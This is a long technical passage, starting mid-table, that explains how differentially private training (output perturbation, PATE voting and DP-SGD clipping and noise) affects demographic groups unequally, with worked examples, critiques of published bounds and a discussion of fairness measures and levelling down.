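| 50 | 4.75, 24.0 | 4.29, 4.98 | 19.3 | 0.69 |

At v = 0.5, the formula ranks the groups correctly but overstates the gap by about a third. At v = 50, it predicts that group b's excess risk is five times group a's, but the true ratio is about 1.2. Noise this large dominates the baseline's predictions, so their confidence makes little difference.

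When the loss is non-convex, an individual group's loss may curve downwards in some directions at a minimum of the pooled loss, so its Hessian trace can be negative. The formula would then predict that noise helps the group. Non-convexity also invalidates the bound on one record's influence, so output perturbation loses its usual privacy guarantee.

Tran and colleagues show that the Hessian trace of a network with one hidden layer also depends on input norms and uncertainty. But the factor multiplying ‖x‖² now depends on the network's weights and the true label, so a larger input doesn't always mean a larger trace. The trace still matters for DP-SGD because DP-SGD adds noise at every step, although clipping is a separate source of harm there.

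### Voting with noise

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) adds noise to labels instead of parameters. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Split the private data into k separate parts and train an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Ask every teacher to label a public record, and count the votes for each label.
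3. Add independent noise to each count, and give the record the label with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public records.
5. Train a new model, the student, on these records and labels, and release only the student.

Each private record influences only one teacher, so changing it can change at most one vote on each public record, and the noise has to hide that change.

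Noise is more likely to change the result of a close vote. Suppose there are two labels and the leading one is ahead by t votes. If each count receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of √2·σ. The label flips when this difference outweighs the lead, which has a probability of

1 − Φ(t/(√2·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 150 teachers and σ = 50, the probabilities are:

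| Votes | Lead | Chance that the label flips |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 0 | 150 | 1.7% |
| 125 to 25 | 100 | 7.9% |
| 100 to 50 | 50 | 24% |
| 76 to 74 | 2 | 49% |

If the teachers agree about most members of one group but are divided about another, the student learns from far more flipped labels for the second group.

Good overall results can hide this difference. Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and drew the noise from a Laplace distribution instead. Their student recognised handwritten digits with 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.2% for a non-private model. The top label led by an average of more than 150 votes, or 60% of the teachers. By their formula, any one rival label has at most a 0.13% chance of winning when the lead is 150 votes, but at most a 38% chance when the lead is 10. The average lead is therefore a poor guide to the records, or groups, with the closest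 votes.

### Excess risk under PATE

Tran and Fioretto measure excess risk against a student trained on the same public records and the same teachers' votes, but with no noise added to the votes. Excess risk therefore isolates the effect of the noise. It excludes the harm from splitting the private data among many teachers, because both students learn from the same teachers.

In the study's definition, the loss compares the student's prediction with the teachers' noise-free vote, not with the true label. If all the teachers are wrong about a group in the same way, the group's excess risk can be close to zero.

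Their bound on the gap depends on how far the noise moves the student's parameters, and a second theorem limits that distance. For logistic regression, it says

E[‖Δ‖] ≤ (1/(mλ)) · Σ p_x‖x‖

where Δ is the change in the student's parameters, m is the number of public records, λ is the strength of the regulariser, and p_x is the chance that record x receives a flipped label. The sum covers all the public records. (The paper sometimes writes the student's loss as a sum over records, but the proof uses an average, so λ has to be on the matching scale.)

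A few close votes can account for most of this bound. Suppose that k = 150 and σ = 50 as before, every public record has the same input norm, and the teachers are unanimous on 90% of the records and split 100 to 50 on the rest. The average chance of a flip is 0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 24% ≈ 3.9%. The split votes contribute about 61% of that average, though they cover only 10% of the records.

The noise in output perturbation averages to zero, but flipped labels always replace the teachers' preferred label with another one, which pushes the student in a consistent direction. The first-order term in the expansion therefore remains, so a group's excess risk depends on its gradient as well as its curvature.

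An earlier version of the study, *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021), limits the excess risk of a single record. For logistic regression, the limit is

|f − y| · ‖x‖ · E[‖Δ‖] + ⅛ · ‖x‖² · E[‖Δ‖²]

where y is the label, coded as 0 or 1. Large inputs therefore matter twice. They can move the student further when their labels flip, and they make a record's own loss more sensitive to any movement. Both versions of the study also limit E[‖Δ‖²], using the square of each flipping probability. The argument only justifies the probability itself, which is larger, so the published limit on this term is too small.

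Tran and Fioretto tested these ideas on four tabular datasets, covering income, bank marketing, Parkinson's disease and credit cards, and on face photos grouped by age. They used 75% of each dataset as private data, trained the student on 200 of the remaining records, and averaged 100 repetitions. The teachers and students were neural networks, so the experiments went beyond the convex losses in the theory. The study identifies four factors:

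- **Regularisation.** The trade-off described earlier, in which a larger λ narrows the gap but reduces accuracy, came from experiments with k = 150 and σ = 50.
- **Number of teachers.** With λ = 100 and σ = 50, more teachers meant fewer flipped labels and a smaller difference in excess risk.
- **Input norm.** Records with larger inputs tended to have a higher excess risk on all five datasets.
- **Closeness to the decision boundary.** Labels flipped more often for records near the boundary, and those records had a higher excess risk.

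The last two results are correlations, and the study didn't vary input norm and closeness to the boundary separately, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

### The number of teachers

Adding teachers looks like an easy way to narrow the gap, because it reduces flipping without weakening the privacy guarantee. The study's privacy formula gives ε ≈ 2.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for labelling 200 records with σ = 50, regardless of the number of teachers. The chance that noise flips a unanimous vote falls from 39% with 20 teachers to 1.7% with 150 and about 0.02% with 250.

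But each additional teacher leaves less data for the others, which can greatly reduce accuracy for a rare group. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) trained models on handwritten digits with 500 training images of "8" and 5,000 of every other digit. They tried 1, 10, 50, 100 and 250 teachers. Ten gave the best and most even results. With 250, accuracy on "8" was close to zero, and an even split would give each teacher only two eights.

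The two studies use different measures, so they don't contradict each other. If none of the teachers can recognise an "8", the student trained on noise-free votes can't either, so adding noise does almost no further harm. The excess risk of "8" could then be close to zero, and the gap could look small, even though the model can't recognise that digit. A study would have to use a non-private model trained on all the private data as its baseline to measure the full harm of choosing PATE.

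Uniyal and colleagues also compared PATE, using 50 teachers, with DP-SGD at the same values of ε. On the handwritten digits, PATE was at least about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on "8". On photos of house numbers, which included half as many eights as each other digit, both methods' accuracy on "8" was below 5%. PATE had additional public images, so the comparison doesn't show that noisy voting is inherently fairer. An organisation without suitable public data can't use PATE.

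## How gradient clipping produces a gap

Gradient clipping can raise one group's loss while lowering another's, because it changes the parameters that training converges to. DP-SGD scales down any record's gradient that is longer than the clipping bound C, which reduces that record's influence on the model relative to records with shorter gradients. If long gradients are more common in one group, the private model fits that group worse and the others better.

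### A two-point example

Suppose the model is a single number θ and the loss is (θ − y)². For 90% of the records (the majority) y is 0, and for the other 10% (the minority) y is 1. Without privacy, the best θ is the mean, 0.10. At that point each majority record has a gradient of 2 × 0.10 = 0.2, and each minority record has a gradient of 2 × (0.10 − 1) = −1.8. The average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, so training stops there.

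Clipping at C = 0.9 leaves the majority's gradients alone but halves the minority's, from −1.8 to −0.9. The average is now 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, which pushes θ down. Training settles where the two groups balance again:

0.9 × 2θ = 0.1 × 0.9, so θ = 0.05

| Group | Loss at θ = 0.10 | Loss at θ = 0.05 | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | −0.0075 |
| Minority | 0.8100 | 0.9025 | 0.0925 |
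| Population | 0.0900 | 0.0925 | 0.0025 |

The majority has a negative excess risk because the private model fits it better than the baseline does. The minority's excess risk is 37 times the population's.

Lowering the clipping threshold C widens the gap. For any C up to 1.8, training settles at θ = C/18, which approaches 0 as C shrinks. Zero is the median of the data, so clipping moves the model from the mean towards the median. Statisticians sometimes do this on purpose to stop outliers from distorting an estimate, but here the outliers are the minority group, so the model fits that group less well.

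Noise would harm both groups equally in this example. The loss has a second derivative of 2 for every record, so the groups have the same Hessian trace. If noise gives the final θ a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.01, each group's expected loss rises by 0.01. The excess risks become 0.0025 for the majority and 0.1025 for the minority, and the pairwise gap stays at 0.10. The noise outweighs the majority's gain, so both excess risks are now positive.

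### The three parts of a training step

Tran and colleagues split the effect of one DP-SGD step into three parts. Let g be the average gradient over the whole dataset, g_a the average over group a, and c the average over the whole dataset after clipping but before noise. For a random batch B, the corresponding averages are g_B and c_B. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives group a's expected loss after the step as approximately the sum of these terms:

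- Non-private term: L(θₜ; D_a) − η·(g_a · g) + ½η²·E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B]
- Clipping term: η·g_a · (g − c) + ½η²·(E[c_Bᵀ H_a c_B] − E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B])
- Noise term: ½η²·v·Tr(H_a)

Here η is the learning rate and v is the variance of the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient.

The non-private term is the loss that an ordinary training step would produce. As in output perturbation, the noise term is larger for groups whose loss has higher curvature.

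The clipping term depends mainly on g − c, the part of the average gradient that clipping removes. If this part points in roughly the same direction as group a's own gradient, the group loses progress that an ordinary step would have made, and if it points the opposite way, the group gains. The rest of the term compares the effect of curvature on clipped and unclipped steps. Tran and colleagues tracked this remainder while training a small neural network and found it negligible.

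The expansion is exact in the two-point example because the loss is quadratic. When θ = 0.10 and η = 0.1, we have g = 0 and c = 0.09, and the step moves θ to 0.091. The clipping term is 0.0163 for the minority and −0.0017 for the majority, and each group's loss changes by that amount.

Anyone computing the noise term should check the value of v. The published theorem uses σ²C², but the paper's algorithm divides the noisy sum by the batch size, so the variance should be

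v = σ²C²/|B|²

The discrepancy arises because the proof adds the noise to the averaged gradient instead of to the sum. Esipova and colleagues repeat the formula as published. The formula still ranks the groups correctly, since the error multiplies every group's noise term by the same factor. But that factor is 1,024 at the paper's batch size of 32, which would make noise look far more important relative to clipping than it is.

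Raising the clipping bound C reduces clipping but increases the noise variance, which grows with C². The noise term therefore tends to dominate when C is large, and the clipping term when C is small.

### Which records have long gradients

For logistic regression, a record's gradient has length |f − y|·‖x‖, where f is the predicted probability of the positive label, y is the true label (0 or 1) and ‖x‖ is the input norm. Larger inputs and larger errors therefore both lengthen the gradient. Tran and colleagues found a similar link between input norms and gradient norms in a small neural network trained on bank marketing data, though it weakened during training.

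Clipping and noise can affect different people. Suppose a record has an input norm of 2 and the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.95. The record is not very sensitive to noise, whichever label is correct. But its gradient has a length of 0.1 if the prediction is right and 1.9 if it is wrong. With a clipping bound of C = 1, clipping leaves the first gradient unchanged and removes almost half of the second. Clipping therefore weakens the correction of confident mistakes, even though noise barely affects those records.

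### A condition based on gradient norms

Tran and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for clipping to harm one of two groups more. Group a has a larger clipping term than group b whenever

‖g_a‖·(p_a − ½p_a²) ≥ 2.5·C + ‖g_b‖·(1 + p_b + ½p_b²)

where p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the records. The proof assumes that each group's loss is convex with limited curvature, that the learning rate is at most 1 divided by the largest of those curvature limits, and that the length of the average gradient hardly varies between batches.

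The condition is hard to meet, especially for a small group:

| Group a's share | Smallest ‖g_a‖ that meets the condition |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26.3·C + 24.3·‖g_b‖ |
| 50% | 6.7·C + 4.3·‖g_b‖ |
| 90% | 5.1·C + 2.2·‖g_b‖ |

The condition cannot hold at the non-private baseline. The pooled gradient is zero there, so p_a·‖g_a‖ = p_b·‖g_b‖. Substituting this into the left-hand side gives p_b·‖g_b‖·(1 − ½p_a), which is smaller than ‖g_b‖ and therefore smaller than the right-hand side. In the two-point example, the condition fails for the minority at every θ between 0 and 1, although clipping clearly harms the minority.

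Esipova and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They trained a neural network on the Adult income data, with equal numbers of men and women, and computed the proof's lower bound on the difference between the groups' clipping terms. Clipping harmed one group more, but the bound was negative at every iteration they checked, so it did not reveal the disparity. One reason is that the proof replaces each product of two gradients with its worst possible value, which discards all information about their directions.

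### Changes in length and direction

Clipping can change both the length and the direction of the average gradient. Esipova and colleagues argue that the change in direction, which they call gradient misalignment, is the main cause of unequal harm from DP-SGD.

Suppose a batch contains one record from each of two groups, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 3), and C = 1. Clipping shortens the second gradient to (0, 1). The average changes from (0.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 0.5), so it becomes 55% shorter and turns about 27 degrees towards the first record's gradient.

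Shortening the original average to its new length and then turning it to its new direction separates the two effects. The table gives each change's contribution to the main part of the clipping term, as a multiple of η.

| Change | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.28 | 2.49 |
| Direction | −0.28 | 0.51 |
| Total | 0 | 3.00 |

In this single step, the change in length harms the second group about five times as much as the change in direction. Over a whole training run, though, the change in direction can matter more. A higher learning rate can make up for shorter steps, and shortening the average gradient doesn't move the point at which it reaches zero, but a consistent error in direction does. In the two-point example, the clipped and unclipped gradients have opposite signs whenever θ is between 0.05 and 0.10, so DP-SGD moves away from the baseline however small its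 steps are. The errors from noise, by contrast, tend to cancel over many steps.

The main part of the direction term is

η·‖g_a‖·E[‖c_B‖·(cos α − cos α′)]

where α is the angle between the group's gradient and the batch gradient before clipping, and α′ is the angle afterwards. If clipping leaves the direction unchanged, this is zero however long the group's gradient is. Otherwise, a longer group gradient makes the effect larger.

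Esipova and colleagues use this expression to derive a tighter lower bound on the difference between two groups' direction terms. The bound also assumes a convex loss and a limited learning rate. In the Adult experiment, it stayed close to the true difference and correctly predicted which group was worse off, even though the experiment used a neural network, whose loss isn't convex.

Their most direct test used the handwritten-digit dataset with few eights. They trained one model with only the length errors from clipping and another with only the direction errors, and added no noise to either.

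| Digit | Accuracy, length errors only | Accuracy, direction errors only | Loss, length errors only | Loss, direction errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 99.0% | 96.8% | 0.002 | 0.076 |
| "8" | 93.5% | 84.1% | 0.005 | 0.518 |

Accuracy was lower with direction errors than with length errors for both digits, and much lower for "8". This supports the argument, but it doesn't show how much harm either error does on its own, because the comparison has no matching model without errors. The study's ordinary non-private model, reported separately, classified 84.3% of the eights correctly. Compared with that model, accuracy on the eights was only slightly lower with direction errors and was 9 points higher with length errors. Different training settings might explain this.

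The losses also can't come from the same images as the accuracies. A wrong prediction gives the correct label a probability of at most 50%, so it adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. An error rate of 6.5% therefore implies an average loss of at least 0.045, nine times the reported 0.005. The losses may have been measured on the training images.

Length and direction can be separated in more than one way. Turning the gradient before shortening it would change the values of both terms, and Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that neither order fully separates length from direction. Their further evidence comes from training methods that scale nearly all gradients by the same factor. These methods almost eliminated the direction term and narrowed the final gap, even though the length and noise terms increased.

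### Why the steps don't add up

Esipova and colleagues warn that adding up the clipping and noise terms from every step doesn't give the final model's excess risk. Excess risk compares the finished private model with a fixed baseline, while each one-step term compares a private step with an ordinary step from the private model's current parameters.

In the two-point example, adding up the clipping terms overstates the minority's excess risk. Once θ reaches 0.05, the clipped average gradient is zero and θ stops changing. An unclipped step from there, with η = 0.1, would move θ to 0.06 and lower the minority's loss by 0.0189, so the minority's clipping term is 0.0189 at every later step. Over another 100 steps these terms add up to 1.89, about 20 times the minority's actual excess risk of 0.0925.

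Clipping and noise can also interact. In the 2019 digit experiment, either one alone lowered accuracy on "8" by 4 points, but together they lowered it by 20. One-step terms help identify what is widening the gap between groups at a given moment, but measuring the final gap requires training the models to the end.

### Whether small groups suffer more

Researchers disagree about how much group size matters. According to Demelius and colleagues, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) identified imbalance as a main cause of the gap, because underrepresented groups produce larger gradients and clipping affects them more. But Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found cases where DP-SGD harmed a larger group more than a smaller one, or harmed one of two equally large groups more than the other. They used the skewed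 digits, the Adult data and a Dutch census.

| Data | Group | Records | Accuracy, non-private | Accuracy, private | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 6.55 | "2" | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 7.1 |
| | "8" | 500 | 92.9% | 24.9% | 68.1 |
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7.4 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 2.8 |
| Dutch census, ε = 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15.3 |
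| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 4.7 |

In all three cases, the group that lost more accuracy also had larger gradients on average. For the digits, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of eights. The class contributes little to each update, so the model learns it slowly, and its gradients stay large and are clipped more. For the census data, they suggest that the men's records were harder for the model to fit.

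The Dutch result is the stronger counterexample. The groups were almost the same size, and the non-private model was more accurate for men, so neither small size nor poor initial performance explains why men lost more accuracy. The Adult result is harder to interpret. For each sex, the private model was about as accurate as one that predicts a low income for everyone. It had probably stopped identifying high earners, and men lost more accuracy because a larger share of them earn high incomes.

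Groups can differ in excess risk even when they are the same size. With equal numbers of men and women, Esipova and colleagues still found more harm to men. The excess risk was 0.39 for men and 0.21 for women on Adult, and 0.021 for men and 0.003 for women on the Dutch census.

In a variation on the two-point example, clipping harms the majority group. Suppose group a has 60% of the records and group b has 40%. A third of group a has y = 1, and everyone else has y = 0. The non-private optimum is 0.20, and clipping at C = 0.8 moves it to 0.10. Group a's excess risk is about 0.037, and group b's is −0.03.

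The larger group suffers because all the records with long gradients belong to it. Yet the smaller group has the longer average gradient at the non-private optimum (0.40 against 0.27), because opposing gradients within group a partly cancel. With two groups, the smaller one always has the longer average gradient at that point, unless both averages are zero. Clipping acts on individual records, so the group with the longer average gradient may not be the one that clipping harms more. A study of clipping's effects should therefore report how many gradients in each group exceed C and by how much.

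Something similar may happen with the Adult data. High earners have the rarer label, and about five in six of them are men, so clipping high earners' gradients would mostly reduce the influence of men. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They also derive an upper limit on the error that DP-SGD introduces into a group's gradient:

C/(b_a·ε) + (1/b_a)·Σ max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C)

where b_a is the number of the group's records in the batch and the sum covers those records. The second part is the average length that clipping removes. The first part is the noise, which seems to show that small groups suffer more from it. But the formula treats the noise as if the algorithm had to estimate each group's gradient separately. DP-SGD adds noise once to the sum over the whole batch, so this part doesn't show that noise directly harms small groups more.

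Tran and colleagues tested the effect of group size by removing records from three datasets to change the ratio between two groups. They concluded that size is a minor factor because neither the gradient norms nor the excess risks changed noticeably. Their standard training settings weaken this evidence. With C = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the clipped gradients can move the parameters by at most 0.00001 per step, or 0.1 over 10,000 steps, so the models may have stayed too close to their starting points for group size to have much effect.

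Other work points to additional risk factors. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) covers both minorities and confusable groups, which have similar features. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) compares gradient norms before and after clipping and links larger reductions to worse performance for the affected subgroups. A group's small size can contribute to the harm by keeping its gradients large, but difficult records, unusual inputs or a rare label can also produce large gradients.

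### A theory for two-layer networks

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* extends the analysis to a simple neural network whose loss is neither convex nor smooth. In its theory, unequal performance has three sources: gradient clipping, data imbalance and differences between the groups' features.

The theory describes an artificial classification task with two classes, each containing a common and a rare type of record. Every input consists of two patches. One holds a fixed feature vector u that identifies the class and type, and the other holds random noise with standard deviation σ_p. The feature vectors are all at right angles to one another. The network has one trainable layer, with m filters for each class. Three quantities describe each group (a combination of class and type):

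- the feature-to-noise ratio, F = ‖u‖/σ_n, where σ_n is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each entry of the averaged gradient;
- the clipping factor, Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σ_p√d), where d is the number of entries in a patch;
- the group's share of the training data, γ.

After T steps on n records, the group's test loss is, with high probability, at most the sum of three terms:

- the starting loss multiplied by exp(−k·Λγ‖u‖²T/m), where k is a positive constant;
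- a generalisation error of order 1/(√n·γΛ);
- a privacy error of order m/(ΛγF).

The first term shrinks as training continues. The generalisation error comes from random variation in the data and shrinks as the dataset grows. The privacy error comes from the added noise. For a fixed ε, longer training requires more noise at each step, so this error grows roughly in proportion to √T.

The proof requires batches that contain at least a fixed fraction of the dataset, a small learning rate, and features much larger than both the noise in the data and the privacy noise. It also assumes that the loss on every test example stays above some positive constant.

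In the paper's synthetic experiment, d = 100 and σ_p = 0.2. Using those values, the formula gives the following privacy errors, relative to the group with the smallest one:

| Group | Feature length | Share of data | Relative privacy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common | 4 | 44% | 1 |
| Class 1, rare | 2 | 22% | 2.7 |
| Class 2, common | 1.5 | 22% | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare | 0.5 | 11% | 13.3 |

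The difference in shares accounts for a factor of 4 between the first group and the last, and the difference in features accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3. In the experiment, groups with larger features had lower test losses, and the gaps between groups widened as the noise increased.

Larger inputs make a group less vulnerable in this model because they contain more useful information. Clipping a record's gradient shortens it but keeps its direction, so a larger feature makes up a greater share of the clipped gradient. This seems to contradict the finding that large inputs make a group more vulnerable, but large inputs that don't help identify the class would not have this advantage.

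The theory provides weaker evidence about clipping than about the other two sources. The paper proves both an upper and a lower limit on the expected test loss, but the clipping factor appears only in the upper one. The lower limit depends on the group's share and feature-to-noise ratio. The theory therefore shows that clipping could increase a group's loss, but not that it must. Both limits also describe test loss instead of excess risk, and a small group has a larger generalisation error in the formula even without privacy noise.

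The two experiments on real images have a similar limitation. Neither has reported results for a non-private model trained on the same images, so some of the accuracy losses may not come from private training. The first experiment varied the number of training images of the digit "5" while keeping 3,000 of every other digit. At ε = 3, the private model's accuracy on "5" was 71% with 100 images, 93% with 500, 96% with 1,000 and 97% with 3,000. The second shrank each digit inside a wider border to weaken its features, and the private model's overall accuracy fell from 97% to 86% when the border made up 75% of the image.

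Four studies have trained private digit classifiers with about 500 images of one digit and thousands of the others. Accuracy on the rare digit was 25% for Xu and colleagues, 26% for Esipova and colleagues, 77% for Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and 93% in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. The last study had the strictest privacy guarantee of the four, though its rare digit was a "5" instead of an "8" and its other classes were half as large. Because accuracy varied so much at the same group size, the network and training settings must also matter a great deal.

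## What the gap says about fairness and what it leaves out

The excess risk gap measures how unevenly private training harms groups. Most definitions of fairness in machine learning instead judge how one finished model treats them. Studies of private training often use these three:

- accuracy parity, which requires the model to be equally accurate for every group;
- demographic parity, which requires it to give the favourable decision to the same share of every group;
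- equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

(The true positive rate is the share of people with the positive label, such as borrowers who would repay, who get the positive decision. The false positive rate is the share of people with the negative label who get it.)

None of these definitions separates the disparity that privacy adds from the disparity that was there before.

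Two groups can lose the same amount of accuracy through different kinds of error. Suppose a bank has two groups of 100 loan applicants, half of whom would repay in each group, and the non-private model classifies everyone correctly. The private model rejects five reliable applicants from group a and approves five future defaulters from group b. Accuracy falls by 5 percentage points in both groups, so the gap between the two drops is zero. But the approval rates are now 45% and 55%, and the true positive rates are 90% and 100%. The private model therefore violates demographic parity and equalised odds, which the non-private model satisfied. Measuring the harm by cross-entropy loss would not expose the difference either, because it penalises wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals by the same amount when the model is equally confident in them.

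### Equal accuracy after unequal losses

Tran and Fioretto defend their measure with the earlier example, in which private training lowers the accuracy of two groups from 90% and 80% to 70% each. The table compares this example with two other cases.

| Accuracy without privacy (A, B) | Accuracy with privacy (A, B) | Accuracy cost in points (A, B) | Gap in cost | Remaining accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
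| 90%, 80% | 70%, 70% | 20, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95%, 75% | 90%, 70% | 5, 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 95%, 75% | 70%, 50% | 25, 25 | 0 | 20 |

In the original example, the private model satisfies accuracy parity, but Tran and Fioretto call it unfair because private training lowered group A's accuracy much more. Since excess risk is already the usual measure of how much privacy worsens a model's performance on a population, they regard comparing it between groups as a simple test of fairness. The privacy guarantee strengthens their case because everyone gets the same ε and δ, so group A lost twice as much accuracy for the same formal protection.

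The case against rests on how the finished system treats people. Members of both groups now have the same chance of a correct decision, so group A has a valid complaint only if it was entitled to its earlier advantage. If the non-private model worked better for group A only because the developers had collected better data about it, requiring equal losses would preserve an unjustified advantage. Someone who gives extra weight to the worse-off group might also think that its 10-point loss matters as much as group A's 20-point loss.

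Comparing the groups' excess risk is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the privacy mechanism affects them differently. Accuracy parity is more relevant to whether the model now works equally well for both. But parity is a poor reason to prefer the private model in this example, because group A lost more accuracy and group B gained nothing from it.

### Zero gaps and levelling down

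If private training lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% for group A and from 75% to 70% for group B, the gap in accuracy loss is zero, but the original 20-point disparity remains. A developer could truthfully report that privacy reduced accuracy equally for both groups, even though the model is wrong three times as often for group B as for group A.

The gap in excess risk is also zero when accuracy falls to 70% for group A and 50% for group B. If the two labels are equally common in group B, the model does no better for that group than a coin toss. Accuracy is 20 points lower for both groups than in the milder case, but neither the gap in excess risk nor the remaining accuracy gap shows this.

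Philosophers and lawyers have long debated whether equality has any value when nobody benefits from it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply this debate to fairness methods. They describe "levelling down" as reaching equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. In their view, it happens because researchers measure fairness only as a difference between groups, so their methods have no other aim than to shrink the difference. They give four reasons to reject it:

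- It harms the better-off group for no good reason when performance is valuable in itself. Missing more cancers in one group does nothing for patients in another.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity between groups and adds to stigma.
- It falls short of the substantive aims of equality law, which go beyond identical treatment, and wastes a chance to improve the position of disadvantaged people.
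- It conflicts with many theories of justice. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for the worse-off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. Even egalitarians usually value other things besides equality.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object mainly to losses that do not help the disadvantaged group. Accuracy lost to privacy is lost in order to protect the people in the training data, so that loss alone is not levelling down. But the objection applies when choosing between methods with the same privacy guarantee. Suppose one method lowers accuracy by 5 points for one group and 10 for the other, while a second lowers it by 10 for both. The second has a gap of zero, but it harms one group more and helps neither. A ranking by the gap alone would still put it first. In some published comparisons, the method with the smallest gap leaves both groups worse off than another method would.

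To prevent levelling down, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a level of performance that the model must reach for every group. In the table, a minimum accuracy of 70% would allow the private models with accuracies of 90% and 70% or 70% and 70%, but not the one with 70% and 50%. Someone must decide what minimum is acceptable, which comparing gaps does not require, but harming the better-off group does not help a model meet the minimum.

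### How far privacy can move a fairness measure

If private training changes few of a model's decisions, it can't change any of the standard fairness measures by much. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* turns this idea into a bound. Its main ingredient is the confidence margin ρ, which is the model's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The argument has four steps:

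1. Let Δ be the change that privacy makes to the parameters, as before. Assume that it changes a record's margin by at most L·‖Δ‖. For a linear model, L is twice the record's input norm.
2. A prediction can change from right to wrong, or back, only if L·‖Δ‖ is at least as large as |ρ|.
3. By Markov's inequality, a group's accuracy therefore changes by at most E_a[L/|ρ|]·‖Δ‖, where E_a is the average over group a.
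4. Accuracy parity, equalised odds and, with two labels, demographic parity all depend on weighted sums of accuracies on parts of the data, so each of them has a similar bound.

For accuracy parity, the paper compares a group's accuracy with everyone's. The change in that difference is the group's gap to the population, ξ_a, measured in accuracy for one private model. The bound is

ξ_a ≤ (E_a[L/|ρ|] + E[L/|ρ|])·‖Δ‖

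Small margins make the bound much larger. Suppose L is 2 for everyone, ‖Δ‖ is 0.05, and the margin is 2 for 90% of a group and 0.2 for the remaining 10%. The average of L/|ρ| is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so the bound on the change in the group's accuracy is 9.5 points. The 10% with small margins account for more than half of that. But no prediction can change, because that would require a margin of 0.1 or less. The paper's experiments use a tighter version of the bound that excludes records whose predictions cannot change.

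The remaining question is how large ‖Δ‖ can be. For output perturbation, the paper shows that with probability 1 − ζ it is at most

Λ·√(32·d·ln(1.25/δ)·ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε)

where Λ is the largest norm that one record's gradient can have, d is the number of parameters, n is the number of training records and μ measures how strongly the training objective curves upwards. The bound on unfairness therefore shrinks in proportion to √d/n, so doubling the number of records halves it.

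The experiments used logistic regression models trained with ε = 1 on two datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. The bound on the change in accuracy parity was 9.8 points for 182,339 celebrity photos and 0.26 points for about 1.5 million census records, a difference of a factor of about 37. The census data have about eight times as many records and a quarter as many features, which explains a factor of about 17, so other properties of the data, such as margins and input norms, must also matter. In the 100 private models trained for each setting, the actual changes in accuracy parity were smaller than the bounds but followed a similar trend.

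These guarantees are much stronger than those available for a typical neural network. The formula for ‖Δ‖ requires a strongly convex loss with bounded gradients. The paper gives a similar result for DP-SGD, but its version of the algorithm adds noise without clipping because it assumes the gradients are already bounded, so the result doesn't cover the harm that clipping causes. The bound on the fairness measure holds for any two models that satisfy the assumption about margins, so it would extend to neural networks if someone could bound the distance between the private and non-private parameters.

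The bound also limits changes in fairness in both directions, so if it is small and the non-private model is unfair, the private model can't be much fairer.

### Subgroups within a group

A group's excess risk is the weighted average of its subgroups' excess risks, just as the population's is the weighted average of the groups'. Suppose women lose 2 points of accuracy on average. The loss may be similar for all women, or the 5% who are over 70 may lose 40 points while the rest lose none. If private training benefits some subgroups, the average can be zero even though others are harmed.

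In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) found that private training widened the accuracy gap between subgroups far more than it lowered average accuracy. They fine-tuned a pre-trained image network to recognise hair colour in about 163,000 celebrity photos, with and without differential privacy. The subgroups were combinations of gender and hair colour, and the smallest, blond men, had 1,387 photos. At ε = 0.99, overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.2%, while the gap between the best and worst subgroups rose from 56 to 77 percentage points.

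Blond men make up less than 1% of the photos. Even if their accuracy fell by the full 21 points, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.2 points. But the subgroups depend on the label, so part of the change may be because the private model calls fewer people blond. An auditor can also divide groups by traits unrelated to the label, such as age within gender, but each division leaves fewer test records per group and widens the confidence intervals.

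### Decisions that change between runs

Excess risk averages over private training runs, so it doesn't show whether the same people get wrong decisions every time. Suppose private models are 90% accurate, on average, for a group of 100 people. The models may all be wrong about the same 10 people, or each person may have a 10% chance of a wrong decision in any run. The drop in accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, each person's result depends partly on the random seed.

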